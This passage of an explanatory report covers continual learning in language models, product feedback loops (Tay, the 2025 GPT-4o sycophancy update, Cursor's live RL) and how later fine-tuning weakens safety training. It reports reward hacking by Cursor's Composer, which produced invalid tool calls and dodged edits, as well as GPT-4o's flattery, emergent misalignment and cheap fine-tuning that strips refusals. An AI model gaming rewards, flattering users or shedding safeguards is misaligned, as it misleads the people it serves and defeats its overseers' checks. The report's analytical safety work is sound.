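A model with two weights shows why this helps. Let A's loss be $(w_1-1)^2$, which does not depend on $w_2$, and let B's be $(w_1+w_2+1)^2$. After training on A, the weights are $(1, 0)$. Ordinary training on B changes both weights equally and ends at $(0, -1)$, which raises A's loss to 1. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to $w_1$ only, because $F_2$ is 0, so training ends at $(1, -2)$ and both losses are 0. The method works here because $w_2$ can change without affecting A's loss. If both tasks need the same weight to have different values, as in the one-weight model, the method can only produce a compromise.

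Networks can also lose the ability to learn new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues showed this in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024) by training networks on long sequences of tasks, such as telling apart one pair of image categories after another. The networks gradually got worse at learning new tasks, until they did no better than a shallow network. In an earlier version of the work, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Dohare and colleagues preserved plasticity in their experiments with continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values.

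Later, however, researchers found that continual backpropagation and two related methods did little better than standard algorithms in a constantly changing environment based on the online game Agar.io. All these experiments used fairly small networks trained from scratch, so they don't show how many rounds of updating a large language model could go through before it had the same problem.

### Weight changes from the system's own experience

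The mildest way to change a model's weights in use is test-time training, which adjusts them temporarily for the input at hand. Suppose a model has to solve a visual puzzle after seeing three worked examples. The software makes more examples by rotating and flipping the three, trains the model on them briefly, and then has the model solve the puzzle. The training often changes only a small set of added weights, called a low-rank adapter, which the software discards to undo the change.

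SEAL, a method from MIT, makes the changes last and lets the model choose what to train on. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, tested it on learning facts from short passages. It works like this:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which here is a list of statements that follow from the passage.
2. The software trains the model on those statements, changing its weights from $w$ to $w'$.
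3. The changed model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The software repeats this for five self-edits per passage, picks the one that led to the best answers, and trains the original model to write self-edits like it.

The second step teaches the model a passage, and the fourth teaches it to write better study notes for future passages. Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds of this with 50 passages each, using a model with 7 billion weights, and then tested it on new passages:

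| What the model trained on | Correct answers, one passage at a time | Correct answers, 200 passages at once |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage itself | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own statements, before step 4 | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone had almost no effect. The model needed the same facts written in several forms, and after practice, its versions were about as useful as those written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. However, the researchers had chosen passages that the model already understood when it could see them. For facts like these, keeping the passage in a memory file would have been simpler and probably more accurate.

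The training in a second experiment would be harder to replace with a file. Zweiger and colleagues had a model with only a billion weights choose its own settings for test-time training on eight visual puzzles, with five attempts at each. After practice in choosing settings, it succeeded in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5%). Without that practice it succeeded in 20%, and with in-context learning alone it never succeeded. Settings chosen by people solved every puzzle, though the researchers had picked the puzzles partly because those settings could solve them.

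SEAL does not solve forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits in sequence, the model's answers about earlier passages gradually got worse, though they did not collapse. SEAL is also slow, because checking one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, and the 250 checks in a single round would take two to three hours if run one at a time. The model also has only limited control over its own learning. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, but that in SEAL it supplies only training data and settings to a fixed updating procedure.

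Google researchers have tried to build continual learning into the network's design. In an ordinary language model, the attention mechanism responds to every new token but retains nothing once the context is gone. The feed-forward blocks, which store much of what the model learned in training, don't change at all after release. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, propose filling the gap between these extremes with a chain of blocks that update at different speeds. Block $\ell$ has weights $w^{(\ell)}$, which change once every $C_\ell$ steps:

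$$w^{(\ell)}_{i+1} = w^{(\ell)}_i - \begin{cases} \displaystyle\sum_{t=i-C_\ell}^{i} \eta_t \nabla L\big(w^{(\ell)}_t; x_t\big) & \text{if } C_\ell \text{ divides } i, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$L$ is the loss on input $x_t$, $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta_t$ sets the size of the step in the opposite direction. A block with $C_\ell = 100$ adapts every 100 tokens, and one with $C_\ell = 10{,}000$ adapts a hundred times less often. If new input overwrites knowledge in the fast block, a slower block may still hold it, and some of it can later return to the fast block.

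The full design, Hope, puts these blocks after a module based on Titans, an earlier Google design whose memory weights change while the model runs. In Hope, the module also computes how fast it should learn and forget, so it controls part of its own update rule.

For one set of tests, Behrouz and colleagues took Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights, gave their feed-forward blocks different update speeds, and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The models then had to learn categories in stages, including 150 kinds of customer request. They were more accurate than the same Llama models using in-context learning, and than models using elastic weight consolidation. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also describes a test where models learned two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With in-context learning alone, the second language largely displaced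 the first. A version with three update speeds nearly matched the score for learning one language on its own.

Changing weights in this way may not produce lasting learning. Behrouz and colleagues note that what a model learns through test-time training disappears with the context, and one variant of their design resets its faster blocks at the end of each context. Somebody would have to save the changed weights to carry the learning into a later session.

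Saving separate weights for each user is expensive in a product, because companies keep costs down by processing many users' requests together with one shared set of weights. The essay therefore predicts that companies will start by computing updates offline and sharing them among many users, or by selling each large business a model trained on its own documents. When it was written, the essay identified no leading model that learned by changing its weights after release. The agent products that Froger and colleagues describe in November 2026, including Claude Code and Codex, still store their experience in conversation history, files and memory.

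### How much do current agents learn?

A high score doesn't show that an agent has learned anything, since a strong model may do well with no experience of the task. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with this by running each agent twice on the same problems, once with its earlier experience and once starting fresh every time. They then calculate how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

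$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{experienced}} - r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\text{max}} - r_{\text{fresh}}}.$$

An agent that scores 0.40 fresh and 0.55 with experience, where the maximum is 1, has a gain of 25%.

In one of the six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure column names and scores higher the fewer queries it needs. Halfway through, the tables get new names and formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. Asawa and colleagues often saw agents stick to early, mistaken beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

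Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain, 25.4%, with its whole history left in the context. The same model gained 18.2% with a notepad for its own notes. ACE, a system that maintains a written playbook, cost the most to run and gained only 8.6% with GPT-5.4. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning beats dedicated memory systems, but with GPT-5.4, a memory system called Mem0 gained 20.2%, against 20.1% for the full history. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and no task had more than about 90 problems, so the results may not hold for newer models or for months of use.

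How much an agent appears to learn depends partly on the sequence of tasks it is given. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary task sequences with sequences built so that solutions to earlier tasks would help with later ones. The purpose-built sequences showed clear differences between memory designs. On the ordinary sequences, the gains from memory were often small, and memory sometimes made agents perform worse. *ContinualSkillBench* gave agents 100 connected tasks in each of five fields and found that results also vary with the model and the field.

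Experience may save time without improving the final result. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents a series of machine learning problems with 30 minutes for each. After a quarter of that time, agents that had kept their experience led fresh ones by an average of 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. At the deadline the lead was 1.2 points, and three of the five agents did slightly worse with experience than without. Most comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, so the small differences at the end may be chance. The early lead is still valuable if computing time is billed by the minute.

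Long chains of work remain difficult. In *Continual Learning Exam*, the best system finished all five levels in only 23.3% of tasks.

### Will written memory be enough?

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning in the weights may be closer than most people assume, and its author expects techniques like those in Titans and Hope to reach leading models fairly soon. On this view, in-context learning mostly recombines ideas that a model already has, while changing the weights could let it form new ones. The essay also presents the opposing case that a capable model with a long context and good notes may not need to learn the way people do, just as aeroplanes did not need to flap their wings.

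In the long-session tests, giving models a million tokens of history made them worse, which counts against a simple version of the memory view. But Froger and colleagues also found that training can improve how a model uses its history. They trained a model with 30 billion weights inside long sessions, rewarding it for each task's result and for the results of the tasks that followed. On software problems, which were not part of this training, it scored 6.0 points lower in long sessions than in fresh ones, while a model trained on the same data one task at a time scored 21.9 points lower. A maker can do this training before release and then freeze the weights, so better learning from experience doesn't require weights that change in use.

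Some kinds of change may still require changing a model's weights. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods, mostly on one model with 8 billion weights. No method was best throughout. Methods that rewrote the model's instructions adapted quickly but did worse on later tasks. Training that kept the model close to its earlier behaviour built up knowledge steadily but had trouble replacing outdated facts. Reinforcement learning handled changed facts best, but noisy rewards easily misled it.

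The evidence for weight-based learning comes from models much smaller than the leading ones, and nobody has yet shown that it can run cheaply for millions of users. Written memory is already widely used, and people can read and correct it. Over the next few years, systems are more likely to combine the two, keeping new or rare information in files and moving only what repeatedly proves useful into the weights. *UniMem* (2026), an early version of this, keeps unfamiliar tasks in a searchable store and moves recurring patterns into added weights. It beat the methods its developers compared it with by an average of 4.0 points across three models.

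## What happens when products learn from their users?

Researchers usually test continual learning on tasks with known answers. A product on the market learns from its users, who have their own reasons for what they type, click and praise. Good public accounts exist of three cases: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, a 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the coding models that the company Cursor retrains on data from live use.

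### Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, aiming it at Americans aged 18 to 24. Users got it to post racist and sexist messages, so the company took it offline within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets.

The evidence that users corrupted Tay, Microsoft's chatbot, through its learning is weaker than its frequent use as an example suggests. Snopes (2016) quoted Microsoft's launch site, where the company wrote that Tay got smarter the more people chatted with it. Microsoft also wrote there that it had built Tay from public data, using AI and material by a staff that included improvisational comedians. *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) quotes a statement Microsoft issued as the offensive tweets spread: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." In its later apology, the company blamed a coordinated attack that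 had exploited a vulnerability.

Microsoft said that Tay learned from conversations and that users had attacked it. In these statements, Microsoft did not identify the vulnerability or explain what changed when Tay learned, which could have been its weights, a store of phrases, or only the text of the current conversation.

Tay didn't have to learn anything to post many of its worst tweets, because users could tell it to repeat their words. Ingram notes that Coca-Cola had the same problem a year earlier, when the publisher Gawker got the company's bot for retweeting fans' messages to retweet passages from *Mein Kampf*. Repetition doesn't explain all of Tay's offensive tweets, though. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. Tay might have learned that from users that day or from the public data Microsoft had started with, and nobody outside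 the company can tell which.

The repair for Microsoft's chatbot Tay depended on whether it had learned abuse from its users or only repeated it. If Tay only repeated what people told it, its software would have been unchanged, and a filter on its output would have been enough. If it had learned the abuse, Microsoft would also have needed to restore an earlier version. The AI expert Azeem Azhar suggested a list of banned terms, a narrower range of replies, or human moderation for the first few days. Any of these could have blocked offensive tweets, but none would have removed what Tay had already learned. Microsoft had prepared safe, canned answers on a few sensitive subjects, such as the 2014 killing of Eric Garner by New York police, but it had not foreseen enough of the others.

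Microsoft also seemed to have an excellent test record. Tay reportedly resembled or was based on Xiaoice, a Microsoft chatbot in China that had held more than 40 million conversations, apparently without a major incident. By the 3/n rule, that would put the failure rate below about one in 13 million. But that bound was of little use on Twitter, where hostile users were choosing Tay's inputs.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

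GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in early 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. Each update used reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer was correct, whether it was safe and whether users liked it. The weight engineers give each signal shapes how the model behaves.

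The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). User ratings probably increased the sycophancy further, because people sometimes prefer responses that agree with them.

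Each change had looked beneficial individually. Suppose, for example, that the primary signal puts an honest reply 3 points ahead of a flattering one, and each of two changes shifts the balance 2 points toward flattery. The honest reply still wins by 1 point with either change alone, but the flattering reply wins by 1 point with both, so training makes flattery more common. Engineers who tested the changes only one at a time would miss the problem.

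OpenAI tested the combined model in four ways. Its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths and coding, generally looked good. Its safety evaluations mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Experts chatted with the model to form an impression of it, which the company calls a "vibe check". OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it.

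The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. The new reward signal had trained the model to produce similar reactions in users, so a model that had learned to please them would do well on the test.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how OpenAI chose which version of the update to release. Engineers made many candidates and ran A/B tests on the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. Users preferred the replies from a version called HH and were more likely to come back each day when using it. User approval therefore influenced the update twice, once as part of the reward and again when OpenAI chose a version to release. Even if engineers had left the thumbs-up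 and thumbs-down data out of training, choosing the version that users liked best could still have favoured a flattering one.

Accounts differ on how clear the internal warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some were more concerned about tone and style and some thought the model "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, citing three employees, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem before the release. Either way, OpenAI relied on favourable numbers over its testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

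OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. Users complained right away. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the rollback.

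The rollback did not entirely remove the fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing GG's gains in maths, science and coding. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5, a less validating default model.

Flattery can do serious harm when people rely on a chatbot for personal advice. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died. An update that was live for about five days can't account for all of these crises, and a newspaper's count can't show how many would have happened anyway.

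OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B test results look good.

### How Cursor trains on live use

Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by company engineers Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how Cursor uses programmers' responses to these suggestions, drawn from more than 400 million requests a day.

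Wrong suggestions distract people, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

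which is above 0 exactly when $p$ is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average, so the model does better by showing it. One with a 10% chance earns −0.15, so silence is better. In general, a reward of $a$ for acceptance and a penalty of $b$ for rejection put the threshold at $b/(a+b)$. Raising the penalty to 0.75 would move it to 50%.

Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for the size of a suggestion. An advantage of the method is that it doesn't need a separate program to estimate $p$, because the model learns when to make no suggestion as part of learning what to suggest.

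The training method works properly only with data from the model it is about to change, so after each update Cursor has to release the new checkpoint to users to get data for the next step. Jackson and colleagues say this cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the total number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), and the benefit was mostly fewer interruptions.

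Composer, Cursor's model for longer coding tasks, works as an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. Cursor first trains it in simulated coding environments, but it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a further stage that uses real sessions:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, over billions of tokens of interaction.
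2. Cursor's software converts those responses into reward signals.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights.
4. The new checkpoint goes through a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and the process starts again.

One round takes about five hours. In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The improvements in quality are small, and Cursor published them without margins of error. Still, how often edits stay in the code is a better measure than how often users accept them, because people often accept code and delete it soon afterward.

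Live training can't replace simulated training. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast interview, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano points out that people won't use a bad model, so a model must be good before it can learn from them. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied computing infrastructure, adds that a simulation can try the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results. A real request allows only one attempt, and if it fails, a customer gets the bad code.

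### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Composer learned to raise its score in two ways that Cursor did not want. The first involved tool calls, the messages a model sends to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call. Suppose success scores 1 and failure scores -1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a real attempt scores $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$ on average, while an invalid call removes the example from the data and avoids the penalty. Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

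The other concerned clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking a question instead of making a risky edit. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged further questions, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. The engineers noticed this in their monitoring data and changed the reward.

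Both hacks resemble Tab's intended behavior. Tab gets a reward of 0 for showing nothing, and Cursor wants it to show nothing when a suggestion would probably be wrong. Composer also avoided a penalty by not doing the work, but a user who asks for a bug fix needs an attempt.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since any flaw in how Cursor collects or scores its data can become a way to cheat. But they argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing reveals the cheating. Real users want working code and react badly when they don't get it, so each attempted hack becomes in effect a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model.

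The GPT-4o update shows how much depends on that "if". Users who tried HH before its release preferred it to the alternatives. The reward captured something they wanted, at least when they rated a reply, but OpenAI later said it had focused too much on such short-term feedback. Someone who is told that a bad business plan is brilliant may click thumbs-up immediately and lose money a year later, but the feedback on that reply won't record the loss.

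Real users did expose the flattery within days, which is a point in Cursor's favour. But they did it through public complaints after the full release, whereas the ratings and the A/B test had been positive.

Cursor is in a better position than OpenAI was because code that doesn't work usually fails when somebody runs it. This only protects against faults that appear soon. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If an attacker finds a security hole in that edit a year later, the user will probably have been satisfied and kept the edit, and training will have rewarded it. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That should reveal more faults, but not those that take months to appear.

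Cursor's example of the clarifying questions also fits the argument poorly. The engineers caught that problem by watching the edit rate, not because users' reactions had lowered the score. Users' reactions are therefore good evidence about faults that people notice and dislike within the period the reward covers. For other faults, a company needs tests whose results don't depend on whether users are pleased.

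### How a system shapes its own training data

In each round of live training, the model learns from reactions to what an earlier version did. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of such loops in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For instance, a bank that thinks a customer is likely to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank's records will then seem to confirm its prediction.

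Write $D(w)$ for the data that people generate when a company uses a model with weights $w$. Retraining then means

$$w_{t+1} = \arg\min_{w} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(w_t)}\big[\ell(z; w)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss. In words, each new model is the one that best fits the data its predecessor helped create. A model is performatively stable if it is already the best fit to the data it creates itself, so that retraining leaves it unchanged.

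Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and the same formula works for a video app. Suppose 70% of viewers would click on a certain video if the app's prediction had no effect. The app shows videos with high predictions more prominently, which raises the click rate by one percentage point for every five points the prediction is above 50%. If the app starts by predicting 50%, then 70% of viewers click. It retrains and predicts 70%, and now 74% click. The next round gives 74.8%, and the rate settles at 75%. The predictions then match the data, so ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal that 5 of the 75 percentage points come from the app's own influence.

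The model with the lowest error in use predicts that about 83% of viewers will click, although only 77% then do. This prediction is less accurate than the stable model's, but it leads more people to click, and people are easier to predict when more of them do the same thing. The average squared error therefore falls from 0.1875 with the stable model to 0.1833. A company that keeps whichever model scores best on live data may therefore choose one that changes its users' behaviour over one that predicts it correctly.

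Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles down if the loss function is smooth and sufficiently curved and if a small change in the model causes only a small enough change in the data. If any one of these conditions is missing, retraining can fail to settle.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studied what happens when a model's influence is large. His example is a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video and promotes the videos with high predictions. In a simple version, the prediction $f$ changes by the rule

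$$f_{t+1} = \frac{s + \beta f_t}{1 + \delta}.$$

Here $s$ is the stable signal, the part of the watch time that comes from the video's own quality. The number $\beta$ measures how strongly the prediction affects the outcome, and $\delta$ is a penalty that engineers can add to discourage large predictions. For a video with a stable signal of 2 minutes and a first prediction of 0, the rule gives:

| Round | Weak influence ($\beta = 0.5$), no penalty | Strong influence ($\beta = 1.2$), no penalty | Strong influence ($\beta = 1.2$), penalty $\delta = 1$ |
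|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 10.7 | 2.2 |
| In the long run | 4.0 | Grows without limit | 2.5 |

In practice, the video's length would stop the growth in the middle column. With the penalty, the prediction settles even though the influence is strong. A video with a stable signal of 4 minutes would settle at 5.0, twice the first video's prediction, so the platform would still rank the two correctly. Hardt takes results like this as a reason to doubt that feedback loops must amplify a model's own behaviour until quality collapses.

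However, the correct ranking depends on the influence being equally strong for every video. Hardt also gives the formula for influence that varies, in which case the ranking can be wrong. Suppose the penalty is the same and another video has a better stable signal of 2.4 minutes but responds less to promotion, with $\beta = 0.6$. It settles at $2.4/(2 - 0.6) \approx 1.7$, below the worse video's 2.5. Content that responds unusually well to promotion gains an advantage unrelated to its quality.

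Hardt's formula also gives a way to measure the influence. In the middle column, the prediction rises by 2.0 in the first round and 2.4 in the second. The second rise divided by the first is 1.2, which is $\beta$. A company that keeps its old checkpoints could in principle use three successive models to estimate how strongly its product shapes its own data. The estimate can fail if viewers' tastes change between rounds for other reasons, and Hardt's mathematics assumes far cleaner data than a real product produces.

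Coding tools have their own feedback problem. Tab, for example, learns only from the suggestions it shows. If a checkpoint stops making a useful kind of suggestion, users can't accept it, and nothing in the data indicates that it is missing. The training method reduces this risk by keeping some randomness in the model's output, so that unusual suggestions still appear occasionally.

### The company as the learner

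GPT-4o and Composer stay fixed between releases, and their companies decide when to replace them. In the notation for a learning system, $w_{t+1} = U(w_t, e_t)$, the update rule $U$ is the company's whole process, including the engineers who choose the reward signals, the software that filters the data, the tests, and whoever approves the release. OpenAI's managers decided to release HH despite several colleagues' doubts. Cursor releases a new version every few hours, so it relies much more on automatic tests to make the decision, which creates statistical problems.

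When a product learns from its users, the cause of a fault may lie in its development process. Composer's broken tool calls came from a rule about which examples to discard, and GPT-4o's flattery came from the balance between reward signals and from a decision to trust an A/B test. An inspector who had only the finished weights could measure how often each model misbehaved, but would have trouble finding out why. Both companies repaired the process as well as the model. Cursor rewrote its rewards, and OpenAI changed its rules for approving a release.

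## Can learning after release undo safety training?

Developers build a chatbot by first training a model to predict huge amounts of text, some of it about weapons and fraud. They then train it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and behave well in general. The order matters because later training can overwrite what earlier training taught, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Developers now put safety training last, so nothing overwrites it before release, or after release if they freeze the weights.

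If a model kept learning after release, safety training would no longer be the last training it received. Subramani and colleagues (2026) call this losing the "last-mover advantage" in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of the series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*. An agent that learns on the job in effect goes through another stage of training, which is aimed at doing the job well and uses examples that nobody picked with safety in mind. Chan similarly points out, in the conference talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, that many alignment techniques assume a single model that doesn't change.

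Learning after release could also undo data filtering. Developers can keep dangerous material out of a model's training text, but an agent that learns after release could pick it up later. An attacker could also feed the agent the material in pieces, which is harder to detect than a single uploaded file.

Experiments show that later learning can weaken safety training, sometimes very quickly and without any harmful examples. There is much less evidence that later learning gives a system new goals.

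### Harmless examples can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small set of examples for a particular job. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues measured how this affects refusals. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, gave each model 330 harmful requests, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5.

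Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, raised the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies with the worst rating from 1.8% to 88.8%. That was a deliberate attack. A more worrying result for learning systems came from Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers. One pass through it raised the share from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. (The starting figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo differ because the tests used different system prompts.)

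Later models have the same weakness. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two models with 7 to 8 billion weights on just 100 Alpaca examples, which took 25 updates to the weights. They also tried giving the models extra safety training first. For Llama 3.1, the share of harmful requests that the model carried out changed as follows:

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Before fine-tuning | After 100 harmless examples |
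|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 59.6% |

Before fine-tuning, the version with 256 extra examples would have tested better than the original, but after fine-tuning it was the worst of the three. With the other model, Qwen 2.5, both versions with extra safety training ended up worse than the original. A perfect refusal score at release is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep refusing after further learning.

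These figures are higher than the 2023 ones partly because Guo and colleagues trained more aggressively. Qi and colleagues had found that larger training steps and smaller batches of examples generally weaken safety training more. The models also lost some general ability. Llama 3.1's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 68.6% to 55.0%.

The damage was easy to repair. Ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful compliance back to 0%, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples. Even forcing the reply to begin with words like "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with the most safety training. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still detects harmful requests, but that detecting them no longer leads to a refusal. They also restored 96.9% of the model's preference for refusing by copying in the final layer's activity from the safe version,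 but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because that activity determines the next word almost directly.

The best argument for repeating safety training during deployment is that its effects are easy to restore when later learning weakens them. Subramani and colleagues suggest that a company could give a learning model a small amount of character training, which reinforces its intended values and personality, each day before releasing the updated version. Cursor retrains and releases a model every few hours, which shows that such a schedule is practical.

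Other attempts at repair have worked less well. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 safety examples into the Alpaca data, they reduced the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies with the worst rating from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples the share was 22.1%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning. In one example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a study of models that process images, further training on harmless data lowered the misalignment score for a model's reply from 95 to 55.

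### Narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also produce bad behaviour unrelated to the training examples, known as emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025 and extended the work in Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to coding. In some answers, it said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. When the newer GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned, the rate was about 50%.

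Training on secure code did not have this effect. Nor did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore think the apparent intent behind the answers matters, not just their content. The models trained on insecure code still refused most openly harmful requests, so a test of refusals alone could miss the problem.

Researchers still disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the 20% figure comes from eight questions chosen for their interesting answers, and that the rate on 48 questions fixed in advance was 6%. They wrote 240 new test prompts and compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code. The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights, showed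 it in both training runs.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 and was still no more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance.

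Betley and colleagues are more doubtful about early stopping. In their runs with a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, misalignment became visible after about 40 steps, while skill at the coding task was still improving. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found no strong case where changing the schedule made a model better aligned while fitting the training data equally well. Early stopping probably helps when the last few percent of performance don't matter. It suits a developer who is training a model for one task and can choose among saved checkpoints, but a system that learns from its work every day has no obvious point at which to stop.

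Few companies would deliberately train a model on sabotaged code, but other triggers are closer to ordinary use. Betley and colleagues cite studies that produced the effect with bad medical advice and with reward hacking. Cursor's Composer, a commercial model, also showed reward hacking, though nobody has reported that it became broadly misaligned as a result.

Further training can also make models misbehave in different ways. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with almost the same overall rate of bad behaviour could show quite different kinds of it. This complicates repeated safety training, because a company must know which behaviour has got worse before it can choose examples to correct it. They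 also cite work in which a repair hid the problem: models passed the standard tests and misbehaved only when a prompt contained a particular trigger.

### Memories of harmless work can have a similar effect

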